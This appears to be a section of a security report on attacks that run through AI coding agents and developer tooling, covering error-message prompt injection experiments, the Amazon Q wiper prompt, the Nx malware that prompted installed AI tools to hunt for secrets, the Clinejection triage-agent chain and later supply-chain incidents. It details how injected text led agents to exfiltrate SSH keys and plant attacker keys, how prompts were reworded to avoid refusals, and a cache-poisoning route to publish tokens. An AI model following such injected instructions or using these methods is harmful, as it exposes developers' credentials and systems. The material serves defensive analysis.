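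At least one real attack has used a coding agent on a workstation. Chandran and Kavitha, writing for the security company CyberProof, describe an incident in which a legitimate, digitally signed agent delivered and ran a credential-theft attack. They discuss it as an example of the risk from skills and plugins that developers install from public marketplaces.

### Error messages from a running program

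Some planted instructions reach the agent only when a program runs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that jqwik, a real testing library, contained a message telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests. The library printed the message with special characters that hid it from people. Hackaday says it is unclear whether the message fooled any agents.

Fu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls a service that the developer's program depends on, such as a backend run by another team. When the agent runs a test and it fails, the service returns an error message that explains the failure and recommends a malicious repair.

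The service has no access to the developer's files or command line, but the agent does. An attacker who takes over one backend could therefore reach the workstations of developers whose agents test against it. This is agent-mediated lateral movement, and it doesn't require the attacker to plant anything on the workstation beforehand.

The researchers built a to-do list application in four programming languages and tried ten attacks on five models, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded against a simple research agent in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). On the Python version, the same attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code.

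These averages cover actions of very different seriousness. Both products always collected the machine's IP address, which a legitimate repair might also require. More worryingly, Codex sent the attacker a test SSH key in 93.3% of trials, and Claude Code did so in 60%. The test key stood in for one used to log in to other machines. Neither product added the attacker's own SSH key in response to a direct request in the message. When the researchers reworded the request as a repair, Codex added the key in 33.3% of trials and Claude Code in 40%.

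The researchers reworded three of the ten attacks in this way. Using those results instead of the original ones raises the averages to about 75% for Codex and 71% for Claude Code. Some of the products' resistance therefore depended on recognising suspicious wording.

The most informative experiment used identical malicious text in three places.

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
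| --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error message from the service | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The agent read the text in every trial, so the difference came from where the text appeared. An error message results from something the agent has just done, and fixing the error is part of its task. A model that ignores strange instructions in a document may still follow them when they look like the next step in fixing the error.

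One of the attacks wasted money instead of stealing anything. The error message contained instructions for the agent to expect failures and retry 100 times. Successful attacks used an average of 2.7 million to 45 million tokens, depending on the model, compared with 3,700 to 9,500 for the normal task. The research agent had no step limit, so a product with one would stop sooner.

Warning the models that error messages might be unsafe did little to stop the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still carried out 94.7% of them and GPT-5.4-mini 66%. A detailed list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6% and 11.3%, but it also made the agents refuse legitimate work. Claude completed only 60.7% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5.4-mini 20.7%.

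Fu and colleagues used one small application and don't claim that their success rates would be the same in real companies. No person approved or refused anything during the trials, so the results don't show how many attacks a developer would have stopped.

### What an approval prompt can catch

An approval prompt can stop an attack when it shows the dangerous action and the developer reads it. In one of the 2025 tests, Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a planted change to the computer's login settings as sensitive and prompted the user to review the commands first. A developer who had asked only for refactoring would have had good reason to refuse.

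Sometimes code or commands can run without the developer's approval because of flaws in the approval system, which vendors can fix. Liu and colleagues list several. Text hidden in source files could make Copilot change the editor's settings so that it stopped asking for approval. In Claude Code, a malicious project could run code before the developer saw the question about whether to trust it. Versions of Cursor before 2.3 let some commands run without asking, even when the developer had approved none in advance.

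An approval prompt that works properly but shows too little is harder to fix. The next table applies when the developer has left approval on.

| Entry point | What the developer is likely to see |
| --- | --- |
| Rule file | The harmful command, possibly described as routine |
| Setup notes | An ordinary command to initialise the project |
| Malicious dependency | A normal build or test |
| Background plugin update | Nothing |
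| Error message | A command that seems to repair the error |

An agent can also put the harmful command in a source file. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling Cursor to write the planted commands into a Python program. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the program contained the malicious code. The researchers conclude that an attack can succeed without automatic approval, because developers often run their programs. That is plausible, but no developers took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have noticed the new code before running the program.

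Suppose an agent asks for approval before running 90% of harmful commands, half of those requests show the harmful part, and the developer recognises half of the harmful parts shown. The developer then stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5% of the attacks. Making the agent ask every time raises this only to 25%. Showing what will run in every request raises it to 45%, if the developer reads the longer requests just as carefully.

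### From the workstation to other systems

A hijacked agent can take an attacker from a developer's computer to several other places.

```
Developer's computer
   |
   +--> code repositories --> pipeline --> published package --> users
   |
   +--> cloud account --> servers, databases and more keys
   |
   +--> package registry --> published package --> users
```

According to Hall and Engelbrecht, their attack would give an intruder any secrets in the developer's environment, such as keys for Anthropic's models and Amazon's cloud, and a GitHub token. The intruder could use these through the developer's computer or copy them and log in from elsewhere.

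An intruder with the developer's GitHub access can read private code and propose or make changes as a member of the project. Being treated as a member gets the intruder past pipeline checks meant to keep strangers from starting an agent. Mandatory review by a second person could still stop a bad change before it reaches users.

The cloud keys give access to whatever the developer's account can reach. If the developer maintains a company's live service, this may include customer data and the keys of other programs. A developer with only a test account would expose much less.

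Some developers also publish packages from their own computers. If the publish token is stored there, the intruder can upload a malicious version without changing the repository or going through the pipeline. Keeping the token in the release job instead prevents this, but the intruder can still try to change the code that the job publishes.

Microsoft plans to restrict which local files and processes an agent can use. Hackaday notes that agents often hold tokens for email, cloud services, GitHub and package registries, so an agent confined to one folder could still use them to do harm elsewhere.

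Attackers can also sort through many workstations to find the valuable ones. The Nx malware searched for sensitive files with AI tools that developers had already installed, and a tampered Claude Code extension sent its operator the names of up to 40 likely secrets per machine, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

An attacker may want access to the computer after the agent has finished. One of the AIShellJack attacks asked the agent to overwrite the file that lists which SSH keys can log in. Four of the five combinations of editor and model did so, which was harmless because the test wrote the same contents back. If a real attacker added a key, it would remain even after the user deleted the poisoned rule file.

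## What did the attacks through Amazon Q and Nx do?

In the Amazon Q attack in July 2025, an attacker put a prompt telling an AI tool to wipe computers into an official Amazon release. An error in the code kept the prompt from reaching the tool, and there are no confirmed victims. A month later, the Nx attack leaked more than 2,000 credentials, mostly from developers' computers. Each attacker got in through an ordinary flaw in a build pipeline, then tried to use AI tools that people had already installed. In the Nx attack, the files those tools found contained fewer than 100 working secrets, and an ordinary script took nearly everything else.

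### A wiping prompt in an official release

Amazon Q is Amazon's AI coding assistant. Developers can use it from the command line or through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is public on GitHub, and AWS built the extension with its own pipeline service, CodeBuild.

CodeBuild needs a GitHub token to read a project's code and set up automatic builds. AWS (2025) describes how an attacker could steal that token with a pull request. CodeBuild ran the proposed code automatically, and that code could copy the build machine's memory, which contained the token. The token for the Amazon Q extension's repository had write access, so the attacker could add code without a maintainer merging it. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the malicious code was automatically included in version 1.84.0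 of the extension.

404 Media first reported the Amazon Q attack in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, after hearing from someone who claimed responsibility. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* repeats this person's dates: a pull request at the end of June from an account with no special access, the malicious code on 13 July, and Amazon's release on 17 July. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the pull request to 13 July, which seems to treat the first two steps as one.

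The prompt described the agent as having file and command-line tools and gave it the goal of returning the computer to "a near-factory state" by deleting files and cloud resources. If Q had followed the prompt, the damage could have spread from a developer's computer to any AWS account the developer was logged in to.

In the Amazon Q attack, code injected into the extension was supposed to start Q's command-line tool and pass it a prompt. SC Media calls this a prompt injection, but it was an attempt to use malware to run an installed agent. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a catalogue entry for the flaw, the injected code ran whenever the extension started, but its call to Q failed because of a syntax error.

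### Did the wiping prompt do any harm?

On 23 July, AWS announced that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no end-users were affected. Two days later, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the Amazon Q extension, but said a syntax error had prevented the code from changing anything in customers' systems.

Corey Quinn, an AWS expert quoted in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, doubted that AWS could know this. The prompt told the agent to log its deletions in a file on the same computer, where AWS couldn't see it. That would be a good objection if AWS had relied on customer reports, but it relied on reading the code, and a call that fails because of a syntax error should fail on every computer. The Stack also says people could see the faulty prompt executing on customers' machines, which fits the catalogue entry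 if they saw the injected code start and then fail to reach Q. Neither Quinn nor The Stack identifies anyone who lost files.

It's also unclear how many people received the bad version. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension, but that counts all installs since it first appeared. Quinn estimates that 1.84.0 was the default version for about two days.

The attacker told 404 Media they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", and The Stack suspects that the error was deliberate. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury told The Stack that the attacker was sophisticated. The attacker waited for a Sunday, used the project's automation account and copied the details of a harmless change. Someone that careful may well have left the error in on purpose, but it could also have been a mistake.

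Bargury is more worried about what the attacker could have done with the same access, such as putting a back door on every machine that used these tools. He asked AWS what else the token could reach and how long its repositories had been vulnerable. AWS has said the attacker also extracted the token for the repository of its .NET software kit.

AWS made the build machine's memory harder to copy, but warned that contributed code can still reach anything else on that machine. It advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, and offers a filter that allows builds only for trusted users. AWS (2026) later dealt with a related misconfiguration in its own public repositories and told customers to check that their filters matched only the accounts they meant to allow.

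### How Nx lost its publish token

Nx is an open-source tool for building and managing large software projects. Like AWS, its maintainers ran strangers' input in a pipeline job that had too much access. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' GitHub advisory, which gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline of the attack in US Eastern time.

On 21 August 2025 the team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. It pasted each title into a shell command, so the runner would execute any command a title contained. Someone pointed this out on X the same evening. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon and believed this had solved the problem. But a pull request can target any branch, GitHub uses that branch's version of the workflow, and some older branches still had the vulnerable one.

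The team had also thought the risk was small because the workflow held no secrets. On 24 August the attacker used it to reach a different workflow that did:

1. The attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title. The team believes it targeted an outdated branch.
2. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so the runner had a GITHUB_TOKEN for Nx's own repository. The token could write as well as read.
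3. The attacker used the token to create a new branch containing an altered script, then started the publish workflow on that branch.
4. The publish workflow had access to the npm publish token, and the altered script sent it to an outside address.

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own post-mortem, describes two settings that made this possible. The repository still gave workflows write access by default, because GitHub's switch to read-only in February 2023 applied only to new repositories. The publish workflow could also be started manually, and anyone with a suitable token could do this through GitHub's API.

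Nx had followed the usual advice and kept the publish token out of jobs that outsiders could start. It had also protected the main branch, so the attacker couldn't write there. Neither measure stopped the attack, because a job that outsiders could start could use a new branch to start the job that held the token.

The Nx attack, like several attacks on AI reviewers, began with text in a pull request title, but a shell executed that text and no model read it. Passing the title through an environment variable would have stopped the shell from executing it, though the same precaution failed to protect Google's issue-sorting agent.

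The attacker waited about two days before using the publish token. The first malicious packages appeared on npm at 6:32 PM on 26 August, uploaded directly rather than through Nx's pipeline. They lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, which later helped the team work out that they hadn't come from the pipeline. But npm let people install them anyway. Nx's maintainers needed two-factor authentication to log in, but a publish token worked without it.

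### What the malware took without AI

The packages contained a post-install script for macOS and Linux. It collected environment variables, where developers often keep keys, and used ordinary commands to get the user's GitHub and npm tokens. *s1ngularity* (2025), cloud security company Wiz's first report on the attack, also lists SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets.

The script then used the victim's GitHub command-line tool to create a public repository in the victim's account and posted the stolen data there, disguised only by several layers of base64. If the victim didn't have the tool, the script posted nothing. Wiz's follow-up, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, suggests that the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up a server that investigators could trace. Posting the data publicly also meant that other criminals could take it.

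The script also sabotaged the computer by adding a shutdown command to files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The terminal would then ask for the user's password and shut the computer down if the user entered it.

Some victims had no Nx projects. At the time, Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code, installed the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware. Wiz also saw the malware run in build pipelines, including GitHub Actions.

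### How Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q responded

The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with options that turn off requests for approval, and prompted them to search the computer for interesting files and list their locations. The malware then uploaded the files' contents. Most versions of the prompt told the AI not to open the files except to check their type, which may have made the job look less like theft.

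Wiz found three main versions of the prompt. The first named folders and file patterns associated with wallets and keys. The second described the AI as an authorised penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems, and Wiz links that phrase to refusals. The third asked for configuration files and excluded source code. Wiz interprets these changes as an attacker tuning the prompt during the attack. Publication times in Nx's advisory suggest the versions overlapped somewhat, since a package with the first prompt appeared 22 minutes after one with the second.

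Two companies measured how well the AI search worked. One was GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked secrets on GitHub, which published its results in *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025).

| | GitGuardian | Wiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims with at least one AI tool | 33% | About 50% |
| How often the search worked | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the list (26%) | Under a quarter of cases led to stolen files |

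The two success rates are similar but probably have different denominators. GitGuardian counted only systems where the malware had targeted an AI tool. Wiz seems to have counted all victims, because it found uploaded files in 250 of the thousand or more cases it examined. If so, and if about half of the victims had an AI tool, the search produced results for up to half of those who did. That would be nearly twice GitGuardian's rate, and neither company explains the difference.

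GitGuardian attributes many of the 271 failures to refusals, and some tools replied that they wouldn't carry out what looked like credential harvesting. Wiz's breakdown also lists other causes. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Q behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it could only search its current working folder by default. Other tools had no credit left, had expired or missing logins, or still needed the user to accept the option that skipped approval.

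Even when the AI completed its search, it often found nothing useful. In many cases it looked only in Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz first reported that the AI-powered activity succeeded in "hundreds of cases", which is true if success means uploading a file. The later analysis found fewer than 100 different working secrets in 20,000 uploaded files. Most were keys for AI services and cloud platforms, and Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

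Wiz counted more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the whole attack, so the AI search contributed less than 5% of them. GitGuardian found 2,349 secrets, of which about 1,100 still worked when it checked. Measured against that smaller number, the AI search's share could be as high as 9%.

### How large was the Nx attack?

According to Nx's advisory, most of the packages were available for four hours and 12 minutes, from 6:32 PM to 10:44 PM. Two less prominent packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after publication. Strumpflohner says the packages were available for four hours. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise NX developer package* gives five hours and 20 minutes, but the advisory is closer to the events and lists removal times.

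Users reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 PM, but nobody on the team noticed until 9:58 PM. In the meantime, the attacker published two more versions of Nx. Npm removed the main packages at 10:44 PM.

Estimates of Nx's popularity vary even more. Strumpflohner gives about 6 million installs a week. *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft* (Gooding, 2025) gives over 4.6 million downloads, and The Hacker News (2025) gives over 3.5 million. None of these is a count of victims. If 6 million installs were spread evenly over a week, about 150,000 would fall in any period of four hours and 12 minutes, but many projects specify an older version and would not have received the malware.

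Investigators could count victims more directly because the malware left public repositories behind. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* used public records of GitHub activity.

| Investigator | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiz | Over 1,700 | Users whose secrets became public |
| GitGuardian | 1,079 | Repositories with at least one secret, leaked within about 15 hours on 27 August |
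| Socket | More than 1,000 | Accounts in which the malware created a repository |

Wiz's figure is the best estimate of how many people had credentials exposed, because it covers more than one day and counts users. All three figures leave out people who ran the malware but didn't have the GitHub tool it needed to post their data.

GitHub disabled the repositories at about 9 AM UTC on 27 August, after roughly eight hours, but this didn't cancel the tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% on the evening of 29 August. After GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, about 5% still worked.

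By then an attacker had already used leaked tokens to log in and make private repositories public, between the afternoon of 28 August and early the next morning, UTC. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, including 11,168 that worked. Whichever repository count is right, this second wave exposed many times more working credentials than the AI search had. In a third wave, starting on 31 August, two compromised accounts were used to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

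### From one developer's token to an AWS administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intrusion at a company that resulted from the theft of one token. Mandiant investigated the intrusion, and Google calls the group responsible UNC6426.

An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which installed the malicious version of Nx. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly. The repository's name and the prompt's wording match the third variant Wiz described, which appeared in packages published at 8:37 PM, so the malware probably infected the employee's computer during the last two hours before npm removed the packages.

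Google says an unknown group used the token the same day to make its first unauthorised requests to the company's GitHub account. It attributes the next steps to UNC6426:

1. Two days after the infection, the group explored the company's GitHub account with Nordstream, a tool that extracts secrets by running malicious pipeline jobs. This gave it the credentials of a service account.
2. On the third day, it used that account to get temporary AWS credentials. The company's AWS account trusted jobs from its GitHub pipeline, through a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC), and issued credentials to them on request.
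3. The credentials belonged to a role for deploying software with CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates whatever a template describes. The group submitted a template that created a new role with full administrator rights.

The group went from a stolen token to administrator access in less than 72 hours. It then copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them all public. The company noticed three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruders, but by then they had done this damage.

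OIDC is meant to be safer than keeping an AWS key in the pipeline, because there is no permanent key to steal. But an intruder who can run a job in the pipeline can request temporary credentials, as a legitimate job does. The harm depends on what the role allows, and this role could create administrators. After the attack, Nx adopted the same kind of login for publishing to npm and added a manual approval with two-factor authentication for each release.

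The repositories' new names followed the same pattern as those in the second Nx wave, so Wiz and GitGuardian may have counted this company among the victims. Google doesn't say whether UNC6426 was behind the rest of that wave. The token had been on a public page, so a group other than the one that attacked Nx could easily have copied it.

The AI's role in this intrusion is uncertain. Google writes that the malware used an AI tool on the employee's computer to "attempt" a search, but in its diagram of the attack, it says AI helped identify files of interest. Google doesn't report any results from the search. An ordinary command was enough for the malware to get the GitHub token that let the intruders in.

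### Which steps needed an AI agent?

None of the steps in the Nx attack or the UNC6426 intrusion did, and only one used an agent.

| Step | How the attacker did it |
| --- | --- |
| Stealing Nx's publish token | A command in a pull request title |
| Publishing malicious packages | The stolen publish token |
| Running code on victims' computers | A post-install script |
| Taking GitHub and npm tokens | The same script |
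| Searching for more files | Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q |
| Making private repositories public | A Python script and stolen GitHub tokens |
| Becoming an AWS administrator | Nordstream and a role with too many permissions |

A short script could also have done the search without any risk of refusal, because the first prompt was largely a list of folders and file names to check.

Wiz thinks attackers might still prefer an AI tool because it is flexible and may help malware avoid detection. A scanner that detects code for searching a disk may not detect a request in English to do the same thing. But the malware then depends on a working installation, a valid login and a model that will carry out the request, and in the Nx attack these drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

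Several of the failures had simple causes, such as searching the wrong folder, and an attacker who tested the prompts beforehand might avoid them. The low yield in August 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how much a later attack could find. But malware has to be running on the computer before it can start the AI tool, and by then it can already take the tokens whose theft caused most of the damage here.

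The Amazon Q attack depended more on AI, because the code it delivered would have done nothing without an agent to carry out the prompt. The attacker chose to rely on an agent. Someone able to put code into an official extension could have included ordinary commands for deleting files, which would have run without Q. Matt Moore, the technology chief of the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack that AI was "the bait" and that the real problem was badly managed credentials.

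## What happened at Cline and in later attacks on AI developers' software?

In February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding assistant. It was available for about eight hours and installed an extra program on users' computers. The thief probably got the token by hijacking an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, but nobody has proved it. Later attackers targeted other software that AI developers use, mostly with stolen credentials and ordinary malware. In October, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a clearer case of hijacking, in which a coding agent tried to install malware because of instructions in a planted file.

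| Case in 2026 | Way in | Part played by a prompt or agent | Known damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline, February | A stolen npm token | A hijacked triage agent probably exposed the token | An unwanted but legitimate program on users' computers |
| TeamPCP, from March | Malicious packages and pull requests | Some prompt injection, according to Mandiant | Stolen cloud keys, GitHub tokens and AI credentials |
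| Mastra, June | An npm account with publishing rights | None | Malware in more than 100 packages |
| Claude Code extension, October | Cursor's marketplace, by an unknown method | None | A back door, mostly unusable, sent to at most 5,000 users |
| File in a Downloads folder, October | An instruction file of unknown origin | A coding agent followed the file | None, because security software stopped the agent |

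### From an issue title to a publishing token

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a triage agent to their public GitHub repository. They built it with Anthropic's Claude Code Action and turned off the check that limits the action to people with write access. Anyone with a GitHub account could then start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

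There was little for an attacker to steal directly. The job's GitHub token could edit issues but not code, and the only other secret within reach was the key for Anthropic's models. Security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could still get from this job to Cline's publishing tokens:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that looks like an error message and includes a request to install a helper package. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the runner.
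2. The code fills the repository's build cache with junk. A build cache keeps files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. The triage job shared its cache with a job that published a test version of Cline every night.
3. GitHub deletes the least recently used files to make room. The attacker's code then saves tampered files under the names that the nightly job will look for.
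4. At about 2 AM UTC, the nightly job loads the tampered files, which run more of the attacker's code. This job holds the publishing tokens, so the code can send them to the attacker.

The third step had become much easier a month before Cline added the agent. The triage job didn't have permission to overwrite or delete files in the cache, so an attacker had to get GitHub to delete them. GitHub used to remove the excess from an overfull cache only once every 24 hours. On 20 November 2025 it began doing so as soon as a cache passed 10 GB, so a single run of the agent could get the real files deleted and replace them.

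Cline sensibly didn't use the cache in the job that published its main releases, but the tokens for its nightly releases could publish main releases too. Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace and Open VSX, an open-source alternative, give each publisher a token that works for all of its extensions. On npm, Cline used the same package for its nightly and main versions.

The Nx attacker had used one job to start another that held the publish token. An attacker at Cline wouldn't have needed to start the equivalent job, since it ran every night.

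Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, after changing the workflow slightly to show detailed logs. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He had used the cache technique in reports to other projects but doesn't describe trying the whole chain on Cline. Isbarov and colleagues' similar attacks on Anthropic's triage example failed, so success may depend heavily on the wording of the attack or the details of the workflow.

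### The wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received only a ticket number in reply. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. By then the flaw had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after his first report.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), staff didn't notice the mistake because npm's page for the organisation's tokens showed none active. The exposed token didn't appear on that page.

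The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens.

At 3:26 AM Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was a post-install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 AM and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later.

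Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, infers from the package's metadata that the attacker used a long-lived token, bypassing the safer publishing process Cline had set up. That process couldn't protect the package while npm still accepted the old token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

The harm was small. Rizwan says OpenClaw posed no security risk. This slightly understates the risk, because OpenClaw is an agent designed to have extensive access to a computer, but an unwanted copy is probably not much use to an attacker unless someone sets it up and runs it. Neither Cline's post-mortem nor the official advisory confirms the figure in the title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*.

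The attacker could have done far more with the npm token, such as publishing malware that stole passwords. Khan was more worried about a malicious update to Cline's editor extension, because Cline had announced five million installs and many copies update automatically. Cline replaced the tokens for the extension on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised releases of it. The five million figure therefore indicates how many installs a malicious extension update might have reached before that date, not how many people version 2.3.0 put at risk.

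### Did the attacker hijack the triage agent?

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, confirms that someone used a compromised token to publish the release. It rates the severity as low. It does not explain how the token was stolen, and the evidence for the earlier steps of the attack is weaker.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A stranger could make the agent run code | Khan did this in a copy of the repository, and Cline accepts that the flaw existed |
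| Someone tampered with the build cache | Khan found suspicious failures in nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February |
| The tampering began with the triage agent | Khan considers this the most obvious route, but says it is unclear |
| The tampering exposed the npm token | An anonymous person claimed to have working credentials on 10 February |
| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline and the advisory confirm it |

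The failures in the nightly jobs matched a trace left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate cache attacks. He thinks someone may have used it against Cline. But the trace appears when the tool's changes don't work properly on the runner, so it is better evidence of an attempt than of a successful theft. Khan also couldn't tell whether the person responsible was a criminal or another researcher.

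Even so, the triage agent is the most likely explanation. To tamper with the nightly job's cache, an attacker had to run code in a job that shared it, and the agent let anyone with a GitHub account do this. The nightly job also held the token that was used on 17 February. The main alternative is that the token leaked another way, such as from a developer's computer. Rizwan's account doesn't include a malicious issue or any record of the agent acting on one, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

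Security companies have reported the same evidence with very different confidence. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. grith adds that the attacker found the demonstration in Khan's test repository. That is possible, but whoever caused the failures at the end of January can't have learned the method from Khan's article, which came out later. Aikido had described the same kind of misconfigured workflow in December, and Cacheract was already public.

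### TeamPCP

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, is a criminal group that steals credentials through software that developers trust. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group claimed responsibility in late March for compromising several popular GitHub repositories. The affected projects included Trivy, which scans software for known flaws, and LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many providers.

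The group got in through malicious pull requests and compromised packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. It then added a program that stole AWS keys and GitHub tokens from the machines that built the software. It made money from these credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. LiteLLM was a particularly useful target because a company that uses it may keep keys for several AI services in one place.

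Google's May account of these attacks describes no prompt injection. Google writes that attackers in early 2026 had made no breakthrough in getting past the leading models' security, and instead used traditional supply-chain methods.

Mandiant's September report described a larger role for AI. Mandiant had responded to incidents connected with the group in March. According to Help Net Security's summary of its findings, the group stole AI credentials and private AI data, and used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. An attacker might target a scanner by adding a comment to malicious code that describes the code as a safe test file. Mandiant's direct involvement makes the claim credible, but Help Net Security does not name any product on which the injection worked or any theft that depended on it. This is good evidence that criminals have tried prompt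 injection, but much weaker evidence that it worked.

Google's September report describes Dustmaker, malware that the group used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Dustmaker takes tokens from the memory of GitHub runners. The group can then publish malicious packages that pass automated trust checks, whereas the malicious Nx packages lacked a signed record of where they were built.

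Dustmaker also plants or changes files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as a way to hide among files developers seldom look at. Some of those files might also influence how an assistant behaves, but hiding malware in an assistant's folder isn't by itself prompt injection.

Another program attributed to the group, Miasma, was released in June and uses AI coding tools to start itself. According to the security vendor Phoenix Security, the self-spreading program adds itself to the startup hooks of 13 such tools. These hooks are commands that a tool runs automatically whenever a session begins. The model isn't involved in running them, so training it to refuse malicious requests wouldn't stop Miasma from starting. Phoenix also warns that Miasma can wipe a developer's computer if the developer revokes the stolen tokens before disconnecting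 the computer from the network.

Phoenix also blames the group for a break-in at GitHub in May. It says the group used a poisoned editor extension on a developer's computer to copy about 3,800 internal repositories. That would be the largest theft in this series, but it is less well supported than the March attacks, which the group claimed and Mandiant investigated.

Attacks will probably get harder to attribute. TeamPCP's malware is now open source, and Google expects other criminals to imitate it, so finding the same code in a new attack no longer shows that the same people were behind it.

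GitGuardian analysed malware, active in April 2026, that tests whether an AI coding assistant works before using it. Broken tools were one of the problems that hampered the AI search in the Nx attack. The malware looks for six assistants, prompts each for a one-word greeting and uses the first that responds. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. The malware may have no connection with TeamPCP.

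### Malware in Mastra's packages

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI applications. On 17 June 2026, an attacker took over an npm account that could publish Mastra's packages and reissued them with an added dependency, easy-day-js, named to look like the popular date library dayjs. Wiz counted 116 packages reissued within 27 minutes, so the attacker almost certainly used a script.

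Socket's *140+ Mastra npm Packages Compromised in Coordinated Supply Chain Attack* explains that the attacker published a clean version of the dependency on 16 June and a malicious update on 17 June. The Mastra packages accepted the clean version or a newer compatible one, so npm installed the update automatically.

The update contained a post-install script. Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* reports that it downloaded two programs, one that stole cryptocurrency wallets and one that let the attacker control the computer remotely. The script then deleted itself. Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* points out that installing an affected package was enough to trigger the script, even if the developer never ran Mastra or started an agent. The attack reached people who build AI agents, but it didn't use an agent or a prompt, and the same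 method would have worked on any popular package.

Sources disagree on the number of packages. Socket found more than 140. Chainguard reports 143, although its breakdown of 139 packages plus two others adds to 141. Wiz's lower figure may cover only the 27-minute burst.

Neither these figures nor the download counts show how many victims there were. Wiz reports over 28 million monthly downloads for Mastra's packages combined, and Chainguard reports over 30 million. But a project that installs ten of the packages adds ten downloads to the total, and an automated build may download them again every time it runs.

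Wiz says the account belonged to a maintainer, while Chainguard says it belonged to a former contributor. If Chainguard is right, Mastra could have prevented this attack by removing the account's publishing rights when that person stopped contributing. The attacker got in through this account, but that doesn't establish who the attacker was.

### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

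On 29 October 2026, someone added malware to a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the code editor Cursor's marketplace, as the attacker at Mastra had done to AI developers' packages. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered extension was available from about 2:27 AM to 1:35 PM Pacific time, just over 11 hours, and affected at most 5,000 users. Anthropic had not made this version, and Cursor found no evidence of tampering in Anthropic's official distribution.

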